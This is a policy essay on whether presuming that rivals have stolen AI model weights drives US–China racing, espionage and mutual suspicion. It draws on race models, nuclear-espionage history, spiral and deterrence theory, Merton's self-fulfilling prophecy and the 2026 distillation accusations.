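*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that whether a shorter lead makes a race more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and on what the trailing rival can do. The discussion so far is based on the assumption that it does.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. In every round, it chooses whether to deploy or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

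Each state loses 1 point if there is a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner of the race loses nothing and the other state loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them. Because *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

The comparison that matters for theft is between a gap, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a tie, with both at level 2. Let *s* stand for how well the less advanced technology works, and *r* for the small risk of disaster when a state deploys a version it understands well. For certain ranges of the other numbers, there are three cases:

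- If *e* × *s* is no more than 2*r*, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
- If *e* × *s* is above 2*r* but below a further threshold, a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- If *e* × *s* is above that threshold, a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

With moderate enmity, a state that is behind prefers to wait. If it catches up, both states deploy, and the risk rises. With high enmity and a reasonably capable technology, the state that is behind gambles on a version it barely understands because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can do equally well with a version it understands better, and the risk falls. A higher *e* can partly make up for a lower *s*, and vice versa, but both have to be fairly high. A state that is hopelessly far behind does not gamble even when enmity is high.

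Theft may not make a bitter rivalry safer, even if it turns a gap into a tie. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the safety benefit of a tie comes from understanding, because a state at level 2 knows more about a given capability and can deploy it more safely. Someone who steals a model file gets the capability without the developer's experience of how the model goes wrong, so a thief may match the leader's capabilities while being as likely as before to cause an accident.

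Presuming theft is even worse if no theft occurred. In the model, each state can see the other's level. If a leader instead wrongly thinks the rival has caught up, it will behave as if they were tied, while the rival, which knows it is behind, will behave as if there were a gap. With moderate enmity, the leader may deploy early when it could safely have waited. With high enmity, the rival still gambles because its position has not improved. A mistaken presumption can therefore bring the dangers of a close race without the caution that sometimes comes with one.

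Stafford and colleagues also considered what might happen if the great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. They expected bitter enemies to take fewer risks once they had the same knowledge, but they also expected openness to make harmless laggards capable, which could increase risk dramatically. A state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to exploit it quickly. For the same reason, a developer that expects to lose every model after two months may want to deploy each one sooner, even if it sees no point in training faster.

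The paper doesn't show that a shorter lead makes anyone do research faster, because the pace of research in its model is fixed and states choose only when to deploy and how much risk to take. The paper also warns against reading the results too generally. In the model, more enmity never makes a race safer, and the paper suggests that reducing enmity might be better than trying to widen or narrow the gap.

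### What decides the direction

Whether presumed theft speeds up development depends mainly on whether the developer expects its next model to be stolen too. If it expects to keep that model secure, it has a reason to hurry, because the presumed theft has made the race close without reducing the value of winning. If it expects to lose that model as well, hurrying would increase its lead in capability but wouldn't make the lead last longer, so it would do better to spend the money on security.

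The effect also depends on how much faster the developer could go. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. This argument for racing doesn't depend on theft. A developer that already accepts it, and already trains models as fast as its chips allow, could not go much faster if it presumed its models had been stolen. The presumption could have more effect on a developer that had been using its lead to be careful, because that developer could cut back on testing.

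Finally, it matters whether the rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because one side's choices influence the other's. A rival might steal a model out of fear or curiosity without being certain to race whatever others do, but a government that presumes theft may be tempted to treat the theft as proof that its rival is racing.

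## Whether faster development makes espionage more valuable

The loop's second link is that when a developer speeds up, its models improve faster, which should give a rival more to gain by stealing one. Racing also changes other factors that affect the value of a theft, raising some and lowering others.

The expected gain from one attempt to steal a model is roughly

*s* × *u* × *m* × *w* − *k* × *c*

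where *s* is the chance of success, *u* is the share of the model's benefit that the thief can get with the chips it has, *m* is the number of months of work a copy saves, and *w* is what a month is worth to the thief. The last two terms are *k*, the chance of getting caught, and *c*, the cost of getting caught. Racing can push most of these in either direction:

| | How racing could make theft more attractive | How racing could make it less attractive |
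|---|---|---|
| **Months saved** | The developer pulls away from the rival. | The rival speeds up too. |
| **Worth of a month** | A short lead starts to matter more. | A stolen model goes out of date sooner. |
| **Chips needed to use the copy** | The rival gathers its chips into one project. | Newer models need more chips. |
| **Chance of success** | Hurried staff neglect security. | The developer spends more on security. |
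| **Cost if caught** | Relations are already bad, so the thief has less to lose. | The victim locks away its next and better model. |

### How many months a copy saves

Stealing a model saves the thief the time it would take to build an equally good one or wait for a free one. The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of the time saved, since anyone can download an open-weight model. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

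Four months may understate the time a thief would save, because it measures how long ago closed models reached the same score, not how long it would take to catch up. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. For hacking ability, which probably matters more to a spy agency than most skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. A copy of a released model might therefore save a thief four to eight months.

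Faster development makes a stolen copy save the rival more time if the rival doesn't speed up too. Suppose both developers gain 2 points a month and the rival is 8 points behind, so a copy saves it four months. If only the leading developer speeds up to 3 points a month, its lead grows to 14 points after half a year, and a copy then saves the rival seven months. If both speed up to 3 points a month, the lead stays at 8 points, and a copy saves the rival less than three months.

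So far both sides seem to have sped up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Companies in both countries developed AI quickly over that period, but the time that a stolen copy of a released model would save did not grow much. This is weak evidence, because distillation or an undetected theft could have kept the gap steady. Interconnects also criticises such indexes for testing models in simple, standard set-ups, without the tools they were trained to use.

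### What a month is worth

Even if faster development doesn't increase the time a stolen copy saves, a few months can matter a great deal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying during the Manhattan Project, quotes the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. It tested one in 1949, so spying saved perhaps two or three years. In 1950 Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of South Korea, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. He had refused a similar request in 1948.

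Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted what they received, but he accepts that the spies spared the Soviets a lot of uncertainty. Someone who steals model weights has less checking to do, because they can soon find out how good the model is by running it, although this might not reveal whether the developer had tampered with the file.

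A model that could automate AI research, which Aschenbrenner most feared losing, would be just as tempting to steal if its developer took two years longer to build it. A developer that races will have the model sooner, so it has less time to secure the data centre.

Racing also makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. If the best models gain 2 points a month, they will be 8 points ahead of a stolen copy after four months. At 3 points a month, they will be that far ahead in less than three months. A thief who wants to keep up must then steal more often, so racing could lead to more attempts even if it made each one less valuable.

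### Stealing now or waiting

The theft in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), illustrates how these considerations interact. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds a model, Agent-1, that makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company is about six months behind. Stealing Agent-1's weights would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%.

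The 50% speedup applies only to improvements in algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. So China's overall progress would be about 25% faster, which would gain it about three months over a year.

In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese hackers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model that they might not be able to reach. They steal OpenBrain's weights in 2027, as China falls behind in software.

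With the earlier numbers, a theft today would gain the rival 8 points. If it has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 4 points on average. If the developer alone speeds up, a theft in half a year would gain 14 points. Leaving aside the use it could make of a copy in the meantime, the rival should wait if it expects the chance of success to stay above about 29%. Racing can therefore delay a theft, while news that the developer will soon tighten its security could hasten one by giving the rival a reason to act first.

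The story is not evidence that China would behave this way, because its writers chose both the numbers and the outcome. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which may have made the story more plausible but did not test it.

### Spying to find out how far ahead a rival is

A rival may want to know what a model can do even if it doesn't want a copy. Using that knowledge takes few chips, so a rival with a chip shortage can still benefit from it. Faster development also makes this kind of spying more valuable, even to a rival that is keeping up, because intelligence goes out of date sooner. A government that fears a model could give a rival a decisive advantage will want to know about it before it is finished.

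Spying on a model's capabilities can lead to the theft of its weights. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, Chinese spies inside the American companies report what a new model can do, and Beijing then orders its hackers to steal the weights. If the spies had reported that the model was disappointing, Beijing might not have ordered the theft.

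A search for information can also look like an attack. Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argued that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's computer networks. His argument has three parts:

1. **States have to break in early.** A serious cyberattack takes long preparation inside the target's network. A state that wants even the option of attacking, perhaps only as a deterrent, must get in well before any crisis.
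2. **Some break-ins are defensive.** A state can learn what attacks are coming by looking inside the networks of the people who are planning them.
3. **Every break-in to an important network is threatening.** The victim can't be sure what the intruder wants, and the intruder can change its mind. The attacks that wiped computers at Saudi Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive break-in does.

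Buchanan's main example of a defensive break-in comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to stop a group of Chinese hackers, so it hacked five of the computers they worked from. It found the source code of their tools and information about their future targets, which helped it defend American networks. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what China would have thought if it had discovered the operation.

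Spy satellites can observe conventional forces from a distance, but a state that wants warning of a cyberattack has to get inside the other side's network, as a Lawfare review of the book points out. Buchanan adds that the United States probably needs to break in less than other states do, because it can collect much of the traffic from the core of the internet. China may therefore have to break into more networks than the United States to get the same warning.

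Satellites can photograph an AI laboratory's data centre under construction, but they can't show what the model trained inside it can do. To learn that, a foreign agency needs test results, internal messages or a source on the staff. If getting access takes a year and the laboratory finishes a new model every few months, the agency has to start seeking access several models before the one it fears.

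Security staff who catch an intruder reading test results may not know at first whether it wants early warning, the weights or a chance to sabotage the training. A laboratory with good records could often distinguish a completed theft from a look at its test results later, because the results might take up a few megabytes while the weights take up terabytes. Sabotage would also leave altered files. Buchanan's argument therefore applies best to intruders caught before they have done anything that reveals their purpose.

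### Theft in war games

People playing governments and AI companies often steal from each other. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice.

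Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, think-tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 games included an expert in AI development or governance. Twenty-eight games took place in Britain or the United States, so most of the people playing Chinese officials were probably Westerners guessing how those officials would behave.

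Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count. Thefts often stayed secret until late in the game, when players who had neglected security discovered that their work might have been for nothing. Surprisingly often, one alliance was ahead in AI research while the other was better at hacking, and a theft could then change the race very quickly. Some thefts led to cyber or military attacks and others to negotiations. In other games nobody responded, and both alliances went on to deploy the most advanced AI and rolled dice to see whether it was safe.

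The rules made theft likely. Each team had a score for "cyber power", the available technologies included autonomous cyberweapons, and a team's secret research often succeeded only if it could hack others or keep hackers out. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. Their account relies partly on memory, because they filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Players who stole also risked nothing outside the game. The frequency of theft therefore shows mainly that players found it attractive under these rules.

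The games cannot show whether racing made theft more common, because nearly all of them turned into races. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that hacking was more often decisive late in the game, when AI was more advanced, but by then the teams had also built up more cyber power. A better test would have some groups play a slower version and compare the number of thefts. The games are more useful for learning what people overlook, since even groups that included experts often left their models poorly protected until it was too late. Real developers in a hurry could make the same mistake.

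### Why a rival might not bother

A rival that can catch up by itself has less reason to risk a theft. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If racing speeds up such improvements and they become public, the rival will be able to afford its own version of today's model sooner. It may get part of the way by distillation. A government deciding whether to risk a valuable spy to steal a model has to consider what model it could have in six months without stealing one.

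The same improvements also help the companies with the most computing power build still better models. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect those companies to stay ahead even as older capabilities spread, so the benefit of a single theft would fade.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if progress comes mainly from larger training runs. This is a good argument about stolen ideas, which are little use to someone who can't afford the training run, but not about stolen weights, which are the product of that run. The more the run costs, the more a thief saves by copying the weights. A rival that is short of chips therefore has a stronger motive to steal weights, though it can do less with them afterwards.

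Racing can also bring in money for security. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's defences can at first stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers. OpenBrain then improves them to withstand insiders and the best criminal gangs, but protection against states is still a long way off. Real spending could easily follow the same order, because stopping criminals is cheaper, and so reduce the threat from criminals well before it did much about the threat from a rival government.

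Better security could also lead to more espionage attempts. A review of Buchanan's book in Professional Security describes how one state's efforts to keep spies out push the other to become more intrusive. Spies also want to learn how the victim responds to a break-in. A laboratory that improved its defences might therefore lose fewer models and still catch more intruders.

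## Whether suspected espionage makes rivals look more hostile

The third link in the loop is that spying, or even the expectation of it, makes the rival look more hostile. Whether that impression is justified depends on why the rival spies, because a government might steal an AI model either to dominate others or out of fear of being dominated.

### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis compared two accounts of how conflicts grow.

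The deterrence model describes a state that wants gains and tests its opponents. If they give way, it decides that it can safely demand more. The usual example is the 1930s, when concessions encouraged Hitler. The model's remedy is to be firm early and make credible threats.

The spiral model, usually illustrated by Europe before 1914, describes two states that mainly want security but take precautions that frighten each other. Each knows it means no harm and assumes the other knows this too, so when the other arms anyway, a planned attack seems to be the only explanation. The remedy is restraint and reassurance.

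Applied to the theft of AI models, either remedy does harm if the rival is not the kind it was meant for:

| | If the rival mainly wants security | If the rival mainly wants gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats and sanctions** | It feels less safe and spies harder. | It steals less, because stealing costs more. |
| **Restraint and reassurance** | It has less reason to spy. | It steals more, because stealing is cheap. |

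Jervis did not think that either the spiral model or the deterrence model fitted every conflict. The choice between them depends on whether the rival mainly wants security or gain, so a theft is useful evidence only if it helps show which.

### Spirals with and without mistakes

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera complained that Jervis had never explained what a spiral consists of. His *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes conflicts that people enter by accident from those they enter knowingly.

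Sometimes a state knows that its precautions will threaten others and expects a hostile reply, but sees no other way to be safe. Nobody has misperceived anything, and Van Evera calls the result a tragedy. He prefers the name "security dilemma" for these conflicts and reserves "spiral model" for those driven by misperception.

States often wrongly assume that threats will make other states comply. When a threat produces hostility instead, the state that made it decides that it was too mild and makes a bigger one. States also misjudge what their rivals care about. In 1950 the United States failed to realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces far from the Yalu River, on its border with North Korea. A state that makes this mistake harms its rival's interests without meaning to, then mistakes the rival's response for unprovoked hostility.

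Presuming theft could also lead a government to misjudge what its rival has done. If the United States punished China for stealing a model that China did not steal, officials in Beijing would see an unprovoked attack, and officials in Washington would see Beijing's response as further proof of bad intentions. Better information could end this kind of conflict, but it would help much less if the two governments understood each other perfectly and still could not protect themselves without threatening each other.

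Andrew Kydd, who modelled the spiral with game theory in the 1990s, showed that suspicion can grow even if everyone reasons well. Suppose that greedy states always arm, while states that just want security arm only when they are frightened enough. A state that sees its neighbour arm should then think the neighbour somewhat more likely to be greedy. This inference is sound even if the neighbour is only frightened, so two peaceful states can each have good reason to grow more suspicious of the other.

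Kydd's reasoning also limits how much suspicion is justified. A buildup is strong evidence of greed only if greedy states arm much more often than frightened ones, and a state that holds back when a greedy one would have armed gives its neighbours evidence that it is peaceful. Likewise, espionage is strong evidence of greed only if greedy developers spy much more often than frightened ones, and holding back when a greedy developer would have spied is evidence of peaceful intentions.

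### What a proven theft shows

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an American developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is aggressive, meaning that it mainly wants gain, and a 70% chance that it is fearful, meaning that it mainly wants security. Let *a* be the chance that an aggressive rival would steal the developer's model, and *f* the chance that a fearful one would. After a proven theft, the chance that the rival is aggressive is

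0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*f*)

If hostile rivals steal 95% of the time and fearful ones 85%, a proven theft raises the estimated probability that a rival is hostile from 30% to only about 32%. If fearful rivals steal just 20% of the time, the estimate rises to about 67%.

| Chance that the rival is aggressive | Fearful rivals steal 85% of the time | Fearful rivals steal 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
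| Before any evidence | 30% | 30% |
| After proof of a theft | 32% | 67% |
| After proof that there was no theft | 12.5% | 3% |

When nearly every rival would steal, proof that a government could have taken a model but didn't is more informative about its hostility than proof that it took one, because such restraint is unusual. However, it is very hard to prove that nothing was stolen.

The first column is probably closer to the truth for the intelligence services of great powers. A government that fears a rival's AI has good reasons to want a copy, either to catch up or to learn what it is facing. Some people who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union explained themselves this way. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Ted Hall, a Manhattan Project physicist who approached the Soviets in 1944, at age 19. He said he wanted to keep the Soviet Union from becoming "a power subjected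 to blackmail". But Hall's motives differed from Stalin's, and the same bomb design could serve an aggressive government equally well, so it is difficult to infer a rival's intentions from the theft itself.

Repeated thefts are also weaker evidence of hostility than they seem. A government that steals one model because it is frightened and the security is poor will probably steal the next for the same reasons, so the second theft should change estimates of its hostility less than the first.

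### What a presumed theft shows

A developer that has merely presumed a theft should not change its estimate of the rival's motives, because it has observed nothing.

In the example where fearful rivals steal 20% of the time, the overall chance of a theft is 42.5%. If there was a theft, the rival is 67% likely to be aggressive, and if there was none, it is about 3% likely. The developer's original estimate of 30% is the average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of each case. A developer that presumes theft and raises its estimate to 67% is ignoring, without any reason to, the 57.5% chance that there was no theft.

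The reasoning can also be circular. People often presume a theft because they already think the rival is aggressive, and if they then cite the theft as evidence of aggression, they count the same belief twice. A developer that did this with each new model would go from 30% confidence that the rival is aggressive to 67% after the first model, 91% after the second and 98% after the third, without having detected any theft.

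People may still see suspected espionage as a sign of hostility, partly because they tend to explain other people's behaviour by character and their own by circumstances. An American official might think that the NSA breaks into foreign networks because the world is dangerous, and that Chinese hackers do the same because China is aggressive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon that lists this tendency among several systematic biases toward competitive strategies. Kahneman and Renshon drew largely on experiments with ordinary people, so their work suggests a danger but doesn't show how much it affects officials who deal with AI.

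Hearsay may matter as much as psychology in making rivals look hostile. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that certain authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for their armed forces and spy agencies, as Abiri notes. Listeners cannot tell whether Vance has seen secret evidence or is repeating what others presume. If he has seen evidence, they are right to take him seriously. But when several officials repeat the same presumption, they can sound like separate witnesses, and listeners may come to believe something that none of the officials could support.

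Some people also benefit from the belief. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the story of an AI race survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple message, not because it serves security. He overstates the case, since some of the people who fear Chinese espionage have nothing to gain from saying so. Others do benefit, which is a reason to check what they say but does not show that their claims are false.

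### The accusations of 2026

The 2026 dispute over distillation is the closest thing to a public test of how such suspicions affect relations between the United States and China. The test is imperfect because distillation does not involve taking a model's weights and because the accusers said they had evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, is the most detailed report by a company. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax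 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

If this account is accurate, it leaves little doubt about what the companies did, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants. Most of the requests sought help with coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which any company trying to improve its product would want. Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but it did not report seeing them do so. The fraudulent accounts are also weak evidence of the government's aims. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, for national security reasons, so a Chinese company that wants to use it has to hide its location, whatever its purpose.

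Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with the companies it accused, and it argued in the same report that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export limits it has long supported.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent a memo to federal agencies. In the memo, which Asia Times quotes at length, he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill's title, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, shows that its sponsors had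 Jervis's deterrence model in mind. The title also calls distillation "model theft", which makes it easy to confuse with the theft of weights.

Many people in the field regard distillation itself as ordinary. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that it was "not inherently nefarious", since Google and other companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones and academics distil commercial models for research. The American complaint is about scale, secrecy and broken terms of use.

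American and Chinese officials discussed distillation privately in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but said it was open to acting against cases that did amount to theft, a US official told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions "will be on the table" for companies that committed such theft.

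US agencies then linked the accusation against the companies to the Chinese state. On 8 September a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

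A government can know about something without having ordered it, as American officials presumably know about much of what American companies do abroad. If an aggressive government and a fearful one would both let their companies distil foreign models, the advisory should hardly change anyone's estimate of which kind China has. The example with 95% and 85% fits better here than the one with 95% and 20%.

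On the same day as the advisory, Google's threat intelligence team warned in a report that model weights had become valuable targets for espionage. Weight theft is a different danger from distillation, but a reader who saw both in one news story could easily take the distillation campaigns as proof that China had the weights as well.

### How the accusations looked from Beijing

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless in a statement on 9 September, which National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates in full. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports showed them extensively distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

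The charge of double standards is only partly fair. The ministry did not name the American reports it meant, and using a model its owner has published for anyone to download is different from opening thousands of false accounts to get around a ban. But if American companies learn from Chinese models whenever they can, distillation is even weaker evidence of hostile intent.

The ministry noted that security agencies had issued the advisory, and accused Washington of tying the interests of individual companies to national security. It also called the advisory further evidence that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. An earlier analysis from Fudan University (2026) similarly treated the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's progress. Official statements are a poor guide to what officials privately think, but these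 show how an accusation can make the accuser look hostile, as the spiral model predicts.

Publicly presuming that China has stolen American weights could provoke China more if the presumption is false than if it is true. A government that has stolen a model knows why the other side is angry, but an innocent one will look for another explanation and may decide that the accuser is lying to justify an attack it was already planning. A guilty government can also be sincerely offended, because foreign ministries do not always know what their own spies have done.

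### The talks that went ahead

The September accusations did not stop the two governments from talking. The Commerce Ministry's statement repeated that China was willing to hold a dialogue on AI. Within two weeks of the advisory, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. By the 26th the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in China in November and reached an unwritten understanding about military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

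Relations also worsened in other ways during this period. On 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a new American rule, in force since 19 November, covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all such access. The accusations may have contributed to the new limits, because distillation lets Chinese developers partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the United States had been tightening its chip controls since 2022 and might well have done so again without the accusations.

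None of this decides between Jervis's models. The deterrence model would be supported if firmness had reduced distillation. Anthropic accused Moonshot in February and named it again in September, after Bessent's threat, which suggests that accusations and threats were not enough. This is weak evidence, because the September cases may have begun before the threat and sanctions would have been a stronger measure. Steadily growing hostility on both sides would support the spiral model. Their language did harden, and China threatened to retaliate, but Trump and Xi kept meeting. They also had trade and much else to discuss, so their meetings do not show that the accusations left trust intact.

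### Tolerated spying and the case of Alan Nunn May

Governments tolerate a good deal of spying. In 2015 hackers took records on more than 20 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper called China the leading suspect, but said that one had to salute the Chinese for what they had done and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Three months later Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, but they did not restrict ordinary spying.

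Clapper's attitude fits the lesson of the example with 95% and 85%, that if everyone would steal, a theft is weak evidence of who is aggressive. But the 2015 agreement shows that American tolerance had a limit, and model weights fall on both sides of it because they are a company's most valuable trade secret and may also be something a defence ministry badly wants to understand.

The best historical evidence that exposed spying can damage cooperation is the case of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada and was exposed in 1946. He had given the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and information about the reactor at Chalk River. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, relying on a historical study by Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that his exposure may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to international institutions.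 It predicts that AI espionage would create distrust in the same way.

The Nunn May spy case probably made an unlikely agreement on international control of atomic energy somewhat less likely, but there were larger obstacles. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, and it objected to the American plan's inspections and to letting the United States keep its weapons until the new system was working. The essay accepts that the Cold War would have happened anyway.

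Even so, his case is a better guide than the 2015 theft to what could happen if the United States and China tried to limit AI. In 1946, Americans were deciding whether to trust the Soviet Union with the technology its spies had just taken, whereas the agreement about trade secrets did not depend on the safety of personnel records. The talks of September 2026 required little trust because the two governments had agreed only to meet. A treaty limiting the training of dangerous models would require much more, and evidence that one side had stolen the other's weights could easily prevent it.

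Publicity also seems to matter. American intelligence later learned about Hall's spying from decrypted Soviet cables, but it could not use them in court and did not want to reveal that it could read them, so Hall was never charged. Few people knew about him, and politicians faced no public outcry. Nunn May's case, by contrast, was in the newspapers while the future of atomic energy was under debate.

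A presumed theft can cause the same outcry even when there was no spy, and in one respect the suspicion is harder to resolve. Nunn May confessed and went to prison, which at least established that he had spied and for whom. A government that has stolen nothing cannot resolve the suspicion by handing over a spy or returning a stolen file.

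## Whether the loop fulfils itself

An unfounded suspicion can come true if enough people act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) told the story of a sound bank in 1932. Depositors who believed a false rumour that the bank was insolvent rushed to withdraw their money, which made it insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true.

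He also applied the idea to war. If two countries are convinced that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. A belief that would have come true anyway is only a correct forecast, so to show that the loop fulfils itself, one would have to show that the rival would have behaved differently if no developer had presumed its models were stolen.

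### Theft, racing and hostility

The belief that a rival has already copied a model is about the past, so nothing the developer does now can make it true. The loop can at most cause the theft of a later model. A developer that presumes theft may hurry, neglect its security and build a more valuable model, which a rival that had stolen nothing before may then steal. If the developer finds out, it will probably conclude that it was right all along. Merton wrote that self-fulfilling prophecies perpetuate a "reign of error" because people cite what happened as proof that they were right from the beginning.

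Presuming that a model has been stolen can also prevent a later theft. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Security staff who plan as though an intruder were already inside the network hope for this result.

The belief that a rival is racing is more likely to fulfil itself than the belief that a model has been stolen, because the rival can still react. If a developer speeds up because it wrongly believes a rival is racing, the rival may notice and speed up too. The belief has fulfilled itself only if the rival would otherwise have held back.

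A belief that the rival is hostile can partly fulfil itself. Accusations and sanctions can make a government act with hostility, as the spiral model predicts, but they have much less effect on whether it wants gain more than security.

### A belief that no search can refute

A belief in an undetectable theft is durable because no search can refute it, but that does not make it self-fulfilling. An auditor could have refuted the rumour about Merton's bank on the morning it began, but by the next evening the rumour had become true. Believing in an undetectable theft does not change whether the theft happened.

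Merton's main subject was racial prejudice, and one of his cases shows how to tell a self-fulfilling belief from a correct one. White trade unionists in the United States thought of Black workers as strikebreakers, so they kept them out of their unions. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. Black strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. This change showed that the unionists had produced much of the evidence for their belief by excluding Black workers.

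An AI developer could run an equivalent test by no longer reacting to the presumed theft and seeing whether its rival slowed down. No developer is publicly known to have tried this, and one that feared losing a race would be reluctant to. The main evidence therefore comes from theoretical models and experiments, which can at least show what has to be true for the belief to fulfil itself.

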